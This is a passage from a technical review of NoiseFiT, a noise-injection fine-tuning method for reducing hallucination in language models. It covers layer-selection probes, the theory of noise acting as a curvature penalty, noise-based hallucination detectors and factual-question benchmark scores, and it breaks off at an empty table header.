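### Where signals of hallucination are strongest

Another way to choose layers is to pick those whose hidden states carry the most information about whether an answer is false. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest signals are consistently in the intermediate layers, not the last one.

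Wang and colleagues kept each language model frozen and had it answer questions from five datasets. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state at the end of the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen hallucination as less likely to be correct than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The highest-scoring layer varied between models and datasets, so always using the same layer would not work well.

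Their method for finding a good layer uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the smallest number of features needed to describe how a set of hidden states varies. To estimate it, they divide the distance from each hidden state to its second-nearest neighbour among the other examples by the distance to its nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is d, the chance that this ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first in 83% of cases if d is 2, but in only 15% if d is 20. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

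Intrinsic dimension often peaks in the intermediate layers and again, usually higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues propose that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the wording of the next token. Their criterion, the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), works as follows:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer and list the local peaks from first to last.
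2. Discard a peak if the dimension climbs steadily over the next few layers and ends up above it. The window is seven layers for most models and three for Llama 3.2 1B.
3. Choose the earliest remaining peak, or the earliest peak of all if none remains.

The table gives the average AUROC across the five datasets for several ways of choosing a layer. Validation loss is a probe's error on held-out examples, and curvature is how sharply the hidden states change direction from one token to the next.

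| Layer chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| Highest gradient SNR | 0.603 | 0.744 |

FEPoID was barely better than validation loss, but it took about 10 seconds instead of 30 and needs no labelled answers. On the Llama 3.2 models that Khadangi and colleagues also trained, FEPoID averaged 0.754 for the 3B model and 0.706 for the 1B model. Validation loss did slightly better on the 1B model, at 0.711. Gradient SNR measures how consistent a probe's training gradients are, while NoiseFiT's rule measures how much noise changes a layer's activations, so the poor result for gradient SNR is not evidence against NoiseFiT's rule.

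The choice of token also mattered. When Wang and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the answer's first sentence instead of the end of the whole answer, FEPoID's average rose from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama and from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral. The Llama model often kept writing after it had answered, which made the signal less clear. NoiseFiT has no comparable step for selecting tokens.

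Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, also found the best layers near the middle: layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 18 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. NoiseFiT's partial-layer runs probably did not cover Mistral's best layer. Probes at the last layer still averaged an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best one. These probes classified ready-made true and false answers, which is easier than judging a model's own answers. In a small test on Qwen, the main direction that separated the ready-made answers did no better than chance on answers the model had generated itself.

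These results make the middle layers worth testing, but they don't show that adding noise there would reduce hallucination. The probes show where information about errors can be read in a frozen model. Training with noise at those layers could make the model's use of that information more robust, or it could degrade the information. Noise also reaches the middle layers indirectly when it is added to the first layers, but not when it is added to the last.

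Random noise also targets the signal poorly, even in the best layer. Lee and colleagues found that most of the signal lies along one direction, the difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers, and that removing this direction reduced the probes to chance performance. In a hidden state with about 4,000 dimensions, the component of random noise along any single direction is typically only about 1/63 of the noise's total length. Noise with a relative perturbation of 10% would therefore shift the hidden state along that direction by about 0.16% of the state's length.

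The closest comparison of depths comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) compares perturbing all 28 layers of a model with perturbing five early, five middle or five late layers, or only the logits. Perturbing all layers gave the highest average accuracy on single-turn benchmarks, and perturbing only the logits gave the lowest. Perturbing early layers sometimes worked better than perturbing late ones. The method was meant to correct a mismatch between the model that generates the training outputs and the one being updated, and the benchmarks did not test hallucination. NoiseFiT lacks a similar comparison, in which bands with the same number of layers differ only in depth. Such a test for hallucination would also need to equalize the relative perturbation, since noise in all 28 layers may help because there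 is more of it.

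## What theory says noise does to training

On average, training with a little Gaussian noise works like training without noise on the original loss plus a penalty for sharp curvature. This result is three decades old and applies wherever the noise enters the network. It gives a good reason to expect noisy fine-tuning to make a model's answers more consistent, but a much weaker reason to expect it to make them more accurate.

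### From noise to curvature

Take a hidden state with a single number, h, and let L(h) be the loss at that value. Noise changes h to h + σξ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ξ is a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If σ is small,

L(h + σξ) ≈ L(h) + σξ · L′(h) + ½σ²ξ² · L″(h)

Here L′ is the slope of the loss and L″ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Now average over many draws. The average of ξ is 0, so the slope term cancels. The average of ξ² is 1, so the curvature term stays:

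average loss ≈ L(h) + ½σ² · L″(h)

At the bottom of a valley, for example, a step in either direction leads uphill, and it leads further uphill if the valley is narrow. With many coordinates and independent noise on each, the curvatures add up:

average loss ≈ L(h) + ½σ² · Σᵢ ∂²L/∂hᵢ²

The sum of the curvatures is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. NoiseFiT gives each coordinate its own noise scale, so it weights each curvature by its own variance, and the largest coordinates contribute very little.

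In the earlier example about the capital of France, the curvatures along the four coordinates are 0.22, 0.08, 0.89 and 0.74, which add up to 1.93. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 should therefore raise the average loss by ½ × 0.01 × 1.93, or about 0.01. Single draws have a much larger effect. The first draw raised the loss from 0.41 to 0.51 and the second lowered it from 0.41 to 0.35, but over many draws these changes nearly cancel.

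The standard reference, *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995), treats noise in a network's inputs and credits the expansion to earlier work by Webb. The penalty has two parts. The first contains the squared slopes of the network's outputs, so it measures sensitivity. The second contains the curvature of the outputs multiplied by the prediction error, and it has no lower bound, which makes it unsafe to minimise directly. Bishop showed that this second part vanishes at the minimum, because a flexible enough network trained on enough data outputs the average target there. This leaves only the sensitivity penalty, which is a form of Tikhonov regularization.

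Fine-tuning on 832 examples is far from the large-data limit that Bishop assumed. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), on decoding speech from brain recordings, gives two conditions that don't require that limit. The penalty reduces to sensitivity if the network is nearly linear over the range of the noise, or if its prediction is already nearly correct. The second condition usually holds better late in training.

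### Noise in hidden layers

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the result to noise in every layer except the last. The main term of their penalty is

R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² · Tr(Jₖᵀ H Jₖ)

where σₖ is the noise at layer k, Jₖ is a matrix of slopes that describes how the logits respond to that layer's activations, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. A network can lower R by responding less to its own hidden states or by moving to predictions where the loss is flatter.

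They checked the formula on small networks. In untrained six-layer networks, the penalty R was larger than all the remaining terms together for every batch and noise level they tried. Image classifiers trained with R in place of the noise followed nearly the same course as those trained with the noise. In theory and in experiments, R favoured smooth functions, wider margins between classes and better calibration. The wider margins support the hypothesis that noisy training protects fragile facts, but the experiments used small dense and convolutional networks trained from scratch, not language models.

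The penalty is heaviest for layers near the output, because it counts a layer's slope once for every noisy layer before it. Adding noise to the first three layers of Mistral therefore penalises the sensitivity of almost the whole model, while adding it to the last three does not penalise the sensitivity of earlier layers.

NoiseFiT reaches the same penalty through its two extra losses, since its cross-entropy loss comes from the clean pass. The KL divergence between two similar predictions is approximately half their squared difference in logits, weighted by H. At a temperature of 1, the average soft loss is therefore about R. The average consistency loss is about 2R, because two independent draws of noise differ by twice the variance of one. With NoiseFiT's weights,

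average final loss ≈ 0.5 · L_ce + 0.5 · R + 0.1 · 2R = 0.5 · (L_ce + 1.4R)

For the same noise, NoiseFiT thus applies a penalty about 40% stronger than R, the main penalty from putting noise into the cross-entropy loss. The formula also predicts that the penalty grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation, so reducing the base standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the penalty to one ten-thousandth. It also predicts that if the mean entropy falls from 2 to 0.5 during training, the uncertainty factor alone shrinks the penalty twentyfold.

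*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) derives the curvature penalty again for noise in the inputs of image classifiers. With Gaussian noise, the slope term cancels and only the curvature term remains. Impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, shifts the average input, so the slope term doesn't cancel and adds a direct penalty on sensitivity.

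Wiemann and colleagues' training method alternates between clean and noisy epochs, and it improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. The attention-based model did better with Gaussian noise, and the convolutional models did better with impulse noise. The Gaussian result is mildly encouraging for language models, which also rely on attention, but adding noise to pixels is very different from adding it to hidden states. The improvement on clean images may also come from the alternation, which they think helps training escape poor local minima. NoiseFiT doesn't alternate, because every update combines clean and noisy passes.

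### Why the penalty can reward confidence

The factor H in the penalty depends on the model's confidence. The simplest case is a choice between two answers. Let the logit be z = v · h, where v is a vector of weights, and let the probability of the first answer be p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), whichever answer is correct. Noise in h changes z by a random amount with variance σ²‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The penalty is therefore

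½σ² · ‖v‖² · p(1 − p)

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) give this formula for logistic regression in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* and point out that it encourages both small weights and confident predictions. The last factor, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95 or 0.05. A model can therefore cut the penalty by 81% by moving from p = 0.5 to 95% confidence in either answer, whether or not that answer is right.

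Small weights and confident predictions can conflict, because shrinking the weights also shrinks the logit. Which one lowers the penalty more depends on what training can change. The table compares two cases. In the first, the weights stay fixed and the logit changes only through the hidden state. In the second, the hidden state stays fixed and the weights grow or shrink, so the penalty is proportional to z²p(1 − p).

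| Probability of the preferred answer | Relative penalty, weights fixed | Relative penalty, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.23 |
| 92% | 0.074 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.21 |

With fixed weights, the penalty always falls as confidence rises, but with rescaled weights it peaks at about 92% confidence. The rescaled penalty therefore pushes less confident predictions towards indecision and more confident ones towards certainty. This may explain how noise can improve calibration in some networks but reward confidence in others.

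When NoiseFiT adds noise at the last layer, it is closer to the case with fixed weights, because no trainable weights come after the noise. Mistral's predictions did become more confident after noisy training, but its best factual score came from noise in early layers, which later weights can adapt to.

For questions in the training data, training on the correct answer easily outweighs this incentive. In a choice between only Paris and Lyon, ‖v‖² is 9. If σ is 0.1 and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, the cross-entropy loss pushes the logit towards that answer about 500 times as hard as the noise penalty pushes it away. The incentive matters more for other questions, where a general tendency towards confidence can carry over without a training answer to counter it.

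NoiseFiT's consistency loss compares probabilities through the KL divergence, so it hardly penalises a sensitive logit if the model is already confident. A different consistency loss could avoid this problem. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) adds noise to a classifier's internal features and uses a consistency loss that penalises sensitivity equally for all outputs, regardless of how confident the prediction is.

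Randomly zeroing features, as dropout does, also favours confident predictions. Wager and colleagues found that dropout's penalty for logistic regression contains the same factor p(1 − p), but multiplies each squared weight by the squared value of its feature. The weight on a feature that is usually zero therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty in the examples where the feature is absent. In a simulation with 50 useful features, each active only 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones, dropout reached 73% accuracy on the examples with an active useful feature, compared with 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

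NoiseFiT does nearly the opposite, because its noise is strongest on coordinates near the median. Suppose a rare fact depends on a coordinate that is large for one subject and near the median for all others. NoiseFiT would then penalise the model for relying on that coordinate in every text about another subject. If language models store rare facts this way, the scaling rule could make those facts harder to keep.

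### Where the small-noise formula breaks down

The formula ignores higher-order terms, and real training can leave the range where they are negligible. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that added noise to the conditioning input of an image-generating model while fine-tuning it with LoRA for use in detecting artifacts in tissue images. The theory predicts a penalty that grows with the square of the noise, so an eightfold increase in noise should multiply the penalty by 64. The measured benefit stayed flat across that range, so it was not proportional to the penalty, though noise may still have caused it.

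Noise also makes each update less reliable. *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines the random part of the noise's effect that remains after subtracting the average penalty. The added noise was symmetric, but it produced errors in the gradient (the direction and size of the weight update) that were lopsided and included more extreme values than a bell curve would. These errors can keep training away from the minimum. Averaging each update over 16 draws of noise gave a lower training loss than using one draw. On held-out images, convolutional networks trained directly on the average penalty consistently beat those trained with actual noise.

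NoiseFiT uses only a few draws per update, so it can have the same problem. Khadangi and colleagues shorten any gradient whose length exceeds 1, which limits the damage from extreme draws. But if the extreme gradients lie mostly on one side, shortening them also changes the average direction of training.

Even where the formula holds, it doesn't determine what a model will learn to do with the noise. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same curvature penalty for noise in a language model's embeddings, but uses the noise to make the model's answers more varied. It adds the noise to a few formatting tokens in the prompt and trains the model on several good answers to each prompt. The model learns to use the noise to choose which answer to give.

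Xu and colleagues keep adding the noise after training. Turning it off lowered the quality score of stories written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.0 to 45.4, and a measure of their diversity from 41.4 to 37.7. They conclude that the noise works as an input, not as a regularizer whose effect is already in the weights. NoiseFiT's extra losses instead train the model to give the same answer under any noise, so the different outcomes come more from the training targets than from the noise.

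### NoiseFiT's own theorems

Khadangi and colleagues prove several results about NoiseFiT and conclude that the noise is unbiased and variance-preserving, with strong convergence guarantees. They are right that the noise is unbiased at the point where it is added, because its mean is zero and so the average noisy hidden state equals the clean one. But the next layer is non-linear, so its average output generally changes.

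The second claim contradicts the lemma behind it. According to the lemma, the covariance of the noisy hidden state is

Cov(h̃) = Cov(h) + σ²I

where h̃ is the noisy hidden state and I is the identity matrix. Each coordinate's variance therefore grows by σ². A coordinate with a variance of 1 has a variance of 1.01 after noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.25 after noise of 0.5. The proof describes this as preserving the original variance plus a constant inflation, which is just an increase. To preserve the variance, NoiseFiT would have to shrink the hidden state slightly before or after adding the noise. The mistake does little practical harm at low noise, but "variance-preserving" is the wrong name.

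A more serious problem is that the convergence theorem's proof assumes the gradient is right on average whenever the noisy hidden state is right on average. This is false for most curved losses. For example, the loss exp(h) has slope exp(h), which is 1 at h = 0. If noise moves h to 0.5 half the time and to −0.5 the other half, h is still 0 on average, but the slope is 1.65 in one case and 0.61 in the other, for an average of 1.13. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 also inflates the average slope by about 13%. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the inflation is only 0.5%, so the error shrinks much faster than the noise.

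This bias also produces the regularization. If noise left the average gradient unchanged, it would add only random error to training. In NoiseFiT, at a temperature of 1, the soft and consistency losses and their gradients are zero without noise. If the noisy gradient matched the noise-free one on average, these two of the three losses would contribute nothing on average. The theorem assumes that the gradients do match on average, so it excludes the bias, which is the mechanism most likely to make the method work.

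Another theorem in the same paper bounds the average change in the final loss by C · σ_max², where σ_max² limits the average squared length of the noise vector and C is an unspecified constant. This is consistent with the bias, because the curvature penalty also grows with the square of the noise. But the bound is loose, and without a value for C it can't show that the change is small. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of a hidden state's 2,048 coordinates has an average squared length of about 20.

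It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, with suitable step sizes and a fixed rule for adding noise, training should approach a point where the gradient of the noise-averaged loss is zero. That point may not be a minimum of the noise-averaged loss or of the clean loss. NoiseFiT's layer selection and entropy-based scaling can also change the noise-averaged loss during training. The guarantee applies as the number of steps goes to infinity, not to a run of 1,000 steps.

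None of these results concerns whether a model's answers are true. Khadangi and colleagues prove that the consistency loss is lowest exactly when two noisy passes give the same predictions, but a model that always gives the same false answer also meets that condition. Wager and colleagues note that, in the simpler models they study, the noise penalty doesn't depend on the labels or the classifier's accuracy. In the example about France, the curvatures add up to 1.93 whether the capital is Paris or Lyon. Theory therefore supports the expectation that noise makes a model smoother and more stable, but smoothing would favour true answers only if false ones were more sensitive to noise to begin with.

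## Do false answers change more under noise? Tests without training

To test whether false answers are more sensitive to noise than true ones, researchers can add noise to an already trained model while it answers the same question several times, then measure how often the answer changes. This requires no further training. Most of these researchers want to build hallucination detectors that flag unstable answers. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that small disturbances should rarely change a true answer that has a large margin, while hallucinated answers often rest on fragile internal states. NoiseFiT is based on the same assumption.

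### Measuring the spread of answers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, tested six models on three datasets. Their detector handles each question as follows:

1. Draw a noise vector whose coordinates are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, α.
2. Add this vector to the feed-forward activations in roughly the last third of the layers, for example layers 20 to 32 in Mistral 7B. Use the same vector at every layer and every token.
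3. Let the model write an answer, picking each token at random but favouring likely ones (a sampling temperature of 0.5).
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are ten answers.
5. Group the answers that match and compute the entropy of the groups.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.80 if they split seven, two and one, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A question counts as a hallucination if the most common answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose α for each model and dataset from six values between 0.01 and 0.11.

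The datasets are GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems), CSQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense) and TriviaQA (18,669 trivia questions). The table gives the AUROC without and with noise. The AUROC here is the chance that a question the model gets wrong has a higher entropy than one it gets right.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
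| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

Noise never made the detector worse, but the average gain was only 0.011 on TriviaQA, the dataset most like NoiseFiT's questions, compared with 0.046 on the maths problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of noise builds up over the many steps of a maths solution, while trivia answers are short. On TriviaQA, nearly all of the detector's power comes from ordinary random sampling, which produces different answers even without noise.

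Switching off random sampling gives a cleaner test of whether false answers change more under noise, because only the noise can then change the answer. Liu and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B on GSM8K and found that the answers still varied more when the model was wrong. The entropy from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from sampling alone, so the two measures are related but not the same. Harder problems could explain part of the result, because they need more steps, which gives both noise and ordinary mistakes more chances to change the answer.

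This noise also differs from NoiseFiT's in being uniform, never negative and identical across layers. Further tests on Llama 3.2 3B suggest that the first two differences matter little. On CSQA, noise centred on zero gave an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.728 for positive noise and 0.707 for none. Gaussian noise limited to the same range as the positive noise gave 0.726. Sharing the noise across layers mattered more. On GSM8K, independent noise in each layer gave 0.802, compared with 0.827 for shared noise and 0.765 for none. Independent draws partly cancel as the model adds each layer's output to a running total. NoiseFiT draws its noise independently, so the 0.802 result is more relevant to it.

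Liu and colleagues also tried setting α to 30% of the activations' magnitude instead of tuning it for each dataset. The gains for Llama 3.2 3B were then 0.034 on GSM8K, 0.011 on CSQA and 0.010 on TriviaQA. The GSM8K gain is a little over half the gain from tuned noise.

Liu and colleagues found that the choice of layers made little difference once they had tuned the strength of the noise. On CSQA, the AUROC was 0.700 with noise in the early layers, 0.697 in the middle, 0.691 in the late layers and 0.707 in all of them, compared with 0.676 without noise. Noise worked best with a maximum of 0.01 in the early and middle layers and 0.05 in the late layers. They attribute these scores to Llama 2 7B, but the scores for no noise and late noise match those of the 13B model in their main results, so one of the labels may be wrong.

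### Agreement between noisy runs

*NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) lets a model do extra computation before it writes anything by feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input, up to eight times. The method adds noise to the first hidden state it feeds back, with a relative perturbation of 20%, and compares the answers from five runs. The table compares the accuracy of a single ordinary run with the accuracy of the answers on which all five noisy runs agreed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

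| Model | GSM8K, single run | GSM8K, all five agree | MMLU, single run | MMLU, all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.0% | 91.2% | 65.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 93.6% | 53.7% | 85.6% |
| Mixtral | 69.5% | 93.0% | 47.7% | 77.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73.5% | 95.1% | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62.0% | 95.2% | 54.1% | 83.5% |

Agreement between runs usually suggests a correct answer, but gpt-oss-20B is an exception. On MMLU, its five runs agreed on 430 questions, and 262 of those answers were wrong. Its single-run accuracy is also not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test set-up may have suited this model badly. Jerge and Evans report that unanimous agreement brings error rates below 15%, but on MMLU this is true of only two of the five models.

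Most of the improvement in their one direct comparison came from running the model several times. For Qwen on GSM8K, accuracy was 71.0% with one run. A vote among five runs raised it to 76.4% without noise and 78.2% with noise. The test used about 1,000 questions, so the 1.8-point difference could be chance. The comparison measures the accuracy of the vote, so it doesn't show whether noise makes agreement among runs a better sign that an answer is true.

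Zhang and colleagues test noise closer to NoiseFiT's. They add Gaussian noise near the output layer, at the point where a model has finished reasoning and is about to answer. With Qwen3 8B on GSM8K, they could correctly classify 80.7% of answers as true or false from the share of noisy answers that matched the original. That figure should be compared with the model's accuracy, because if the model solved 80% of the problems, calling every answer true would do about as well.

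Zhang and colleagues' main experiment is more convincing. They trained a small add-on to the frozen model that maps hidden states to new vectors, bringing those of matching answers together and pushing those of conflicting answers apart. They then used a probe to separate true answers from false ones. Neither the add-on nor the probe was trained with truth labels. On TriviaQA, the add-on raised the probe's AUROC from 0.592 to 0.885. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe reached 0.866 with noise, but only about 0.75 when they deleted or masked words in the reasoning instead. Stability under Gaussian noise therefore helps indicate whether an answer is true, on factual questions as well as in maths.

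### How much noise a model can take

Instability is informative only if the noise is weak enough to leave most true answers unchanged. Jerge and Evans chose a relative perturbation of 20% because accuracy stayed within 2–5% of its normal level there, whereas much stronger noise made the models answer almost at random.

The amount of noise a model can tolerate varies between models. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer while a model read one of two sentences. They then asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Accuracy stayed above 95% up to a standard deviation of 0.004 in Mistral Small 24B, 0.010 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.22 in Qwen3 32B and 0.27 in Seed-OSS 36B. Much of this nearly 70-fold range may come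 from differences in the size of the models' activations, because the noise was not scaled to them.

### A detector that works the other way round

In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) treat a large internal change as a sign that an answer is true. They give a model a question and a finished answer, add a learned "noise prompt" after the answer, and measure how far the hidden state at a middle layer moves. They argue that stored facts are tightly linked to the input and so react more strongly to disturbances in it. Across four datasets, their detector averaged an AUROC of 0.754 with Llama 3 8B and 0.727 with Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.717 and 0.691 for the best competing methods.

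This doesn't refute NoiseFiT's presumption, because the direction of the effect comes partly from training. Luo and colleagues trained on 100 labelled answers with a loss that favours large hidden-state changes for true answers and small ones for false answers. Without the trained encoder that amplifies the difference, the average for Llama fell to 0.658. The perturbation is also a learned prompt rather than random noise, and the method measures how far the hidden state moves, which doesn't determine whether the top answer changes.

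### From finding errors to fixing them

Even if instability correlates with error, training for stability won't necessarily correct wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' test of Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, noise made errors easier to detect but raised the accuracy of the majority answer only from 23.6% to 24.1%.

Some errors also persist no matter how the question is asked. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered factual questions under many paraphrases, instructions and sampling settings. About 36% of the errors were persistent, meaning no variation produced the correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Another 62% were recoverable, meaning at least one variation produced the correct answer. Uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones.

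A model can make a persistent error while giving a different wrong answer each time. This may be why the uncertainty-based detectors missed persistent and recoverable errors about equally often (34% and 36%). When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", only 4% of errors remained persistent, and the detectors missed half of those.

Other studies confirm that consistent errors are common enough to matter. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes hallucinations that a model produces with high certainty and repeats across different settings. *H-Neurons* (2025) collected 1,000 TriviaQA questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, never declining to answer. If the wrong answer is the same every time, noise would have little instability to remove.

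The correct answer is usually in the minority even for recoverable errors, which look like the best candidates for a method such as NoiseFiT. For the typical recoverable question, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. If noise behaves like paraphrasing, making the model more consistent would tend to favour the wrong answer, which is more common. NoiseFiT's soft loss would also push the model towards the wrong answer on questions outside the training data.

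### A possible cost to detectors

If training makes false answers stable too, detectors that rely on instability could miss them. This is an inference that none of these studies tests.

Suppose a false answer leads its nearest rival by 0.3 in logits and a true answer leads by 1. Noise changes each lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a detector flags any answer that changes at least once in ten noisy runs. Now suppose that training halves the effect of the noise but leaves both leads as they were:

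| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one noisy run changes the false answer | 16% | 2.3% |
| Chance that the detector flags the false answer | 82% | 21% |
| Chance that the detector flags the true answer | 0.4% | almost 0 |

The model is wrong as often as before, but the detector now catches only about a quarter as many errors. In this example, doubling the noise would fully restore the signal, because training reduced the sensitivity of true and false answers by the same factor. More noise would not help if training instead widened the leads of false answers until they matched those of true ones, and NoiseFiT's consistency loss does nothing to prevent this.

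Researchers could test this by running Liu and colleagues' detector on the same model before and after NoiseFiT training. They would need to try several noise strengths both times, because a lower AUROC at one strength could just mean that the detector needs stronger noise on the trained model.

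## Tests on factual questions

The main test of whether NoiseFiT reduces hallucination has 208 short questions in 17 categories, such as "What is the currency of Peru?" and "Who discovered penicillin?" Khadangi and colleagues had each model answer every question five times. Grok 3, which also wrote the questions, judged each answer correct or incorrect. A model's factual score is the percentage of its 1,040 answers that Grok judged correct.

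The models generated at most 50 tokens per answer, at a sampling temperature of 0.5. A repetition penalty made tokens less likely once they had appeared, which probably explains misspellings such as "lizerd" and "electroweek" in answers that repeat a word from the question. Grok did not count these misspellings as errors.

### How much of the gain comes from noise

The table gives the factual scores in per cent. The averages weight every noisy setting of a model equally.

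| Model | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | Best noisy setting | Average noisy setting | Noisy settings that beat plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 48.6 | 54.0 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60.0 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 3 of 4 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 50.6 | 47.6 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 26.4 | 28.8 | 36.6 | 33.2 | 4 of 4 |
| Mistral, 7B | 70.6 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 3 of 13 |

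Plain fine-tuning, without noise, raised four models' scores by 2.4 to 6.6 points and lowered Gemma's by 3.0. The best noisy setting for each model beat plain fine-tuning, by 1.2 points (Mistral) to 7.8 points (Qwen). But only 15 of the 29 noisy settings beat plain fine-tuning, and Mistral's noisy settings scored on average a point lower than it.

The supplementary page *NoiseFiT* reports an average gain of 7.7 points over the base model and a largest gain of 10.2. The scores in the table give an average gain of 7.9 points. Plain fine-tuning accounts for 3.6 of those points. The best noisy settings add the other 4.3, but a typical noisy setting adds only 1.7.

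Some of the gain from plain fine-tuning probably comes from learning the format of the test. Four of the five models had no earlier training as chat assistants, and the prompts used special markers to separate the user's question from the reply. The five base models answered "What is the primary language of Spain?" correctly only four times out of five, though they presumably knew the answer, and all five got it right every time after plain fine-tuning. Google had already trained the fifth model, Gemma, to follow instructions, so it had less to learn about format, which may be why it didn't benefit.

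Plain fine-tuning is the right baseline for noisy training because it teaches the same format. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because the noisy runs also use the soft loss and the consistency loss.

### Which layers and how much noise

The fairest way to compare layers or noise strengths is to change one and keep the other fixed. These are the scores with noise in three layers:

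| Model | Highest SNR, base 0.1 | Lowest SNR, base 0.1 | Highest SNR, base 0.01 | Lowest SNR, base 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 55.8 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 68.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 54.6 | not reported | 53.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 36.6 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 30.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 77.4 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 76.5 |

Gemma's fourth setting, the lowest-SNR layers with a base of 0.001, scored 51.0%.

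Adding noise to the highest-SNR layers gave the better score in seven of the nine matched pairs, with an average advantage of 2.2 points across all nine. If neither choice of layers were better, one of them would still score higher in at least seven of nine pairs about 18% of the time. Including Mistral's three pairs with noise in 12 layers brings the count to 8 of 12, which is weaker evidence.

Gemma's 9.4-point gap also inflates the average, which falls to 1.3 points without Gemma. About half of Gemma's gap comes from 12 questions about where a landmark is located. Gemma scored 20% on them with noise in the lowest-SNR layers at a base of 0.01, but 100% in its other three noisy settings. The low score on questions like "Where is the Eiffel Tower located?" could be due to a problem with the format or the grading rather than forgotten facts.

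A base noise standard deviation of 0.1 beat 0.01 in six of nine pairs, by an average of only 0.8 points. This small difference is surprising if the curvature penalty causes the gains, because the penalty should be 100 times stronger at 0.1 than at 0.01 under the small-noise formula. Either the benefit depends very little on the size of the penalty, or something else produces much of the difference between settings.

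Khadangi and colleagues tested more settings on Mistral than on any other model:

| Layers with noise | Base 0.001 | Base 0.01 | Base 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
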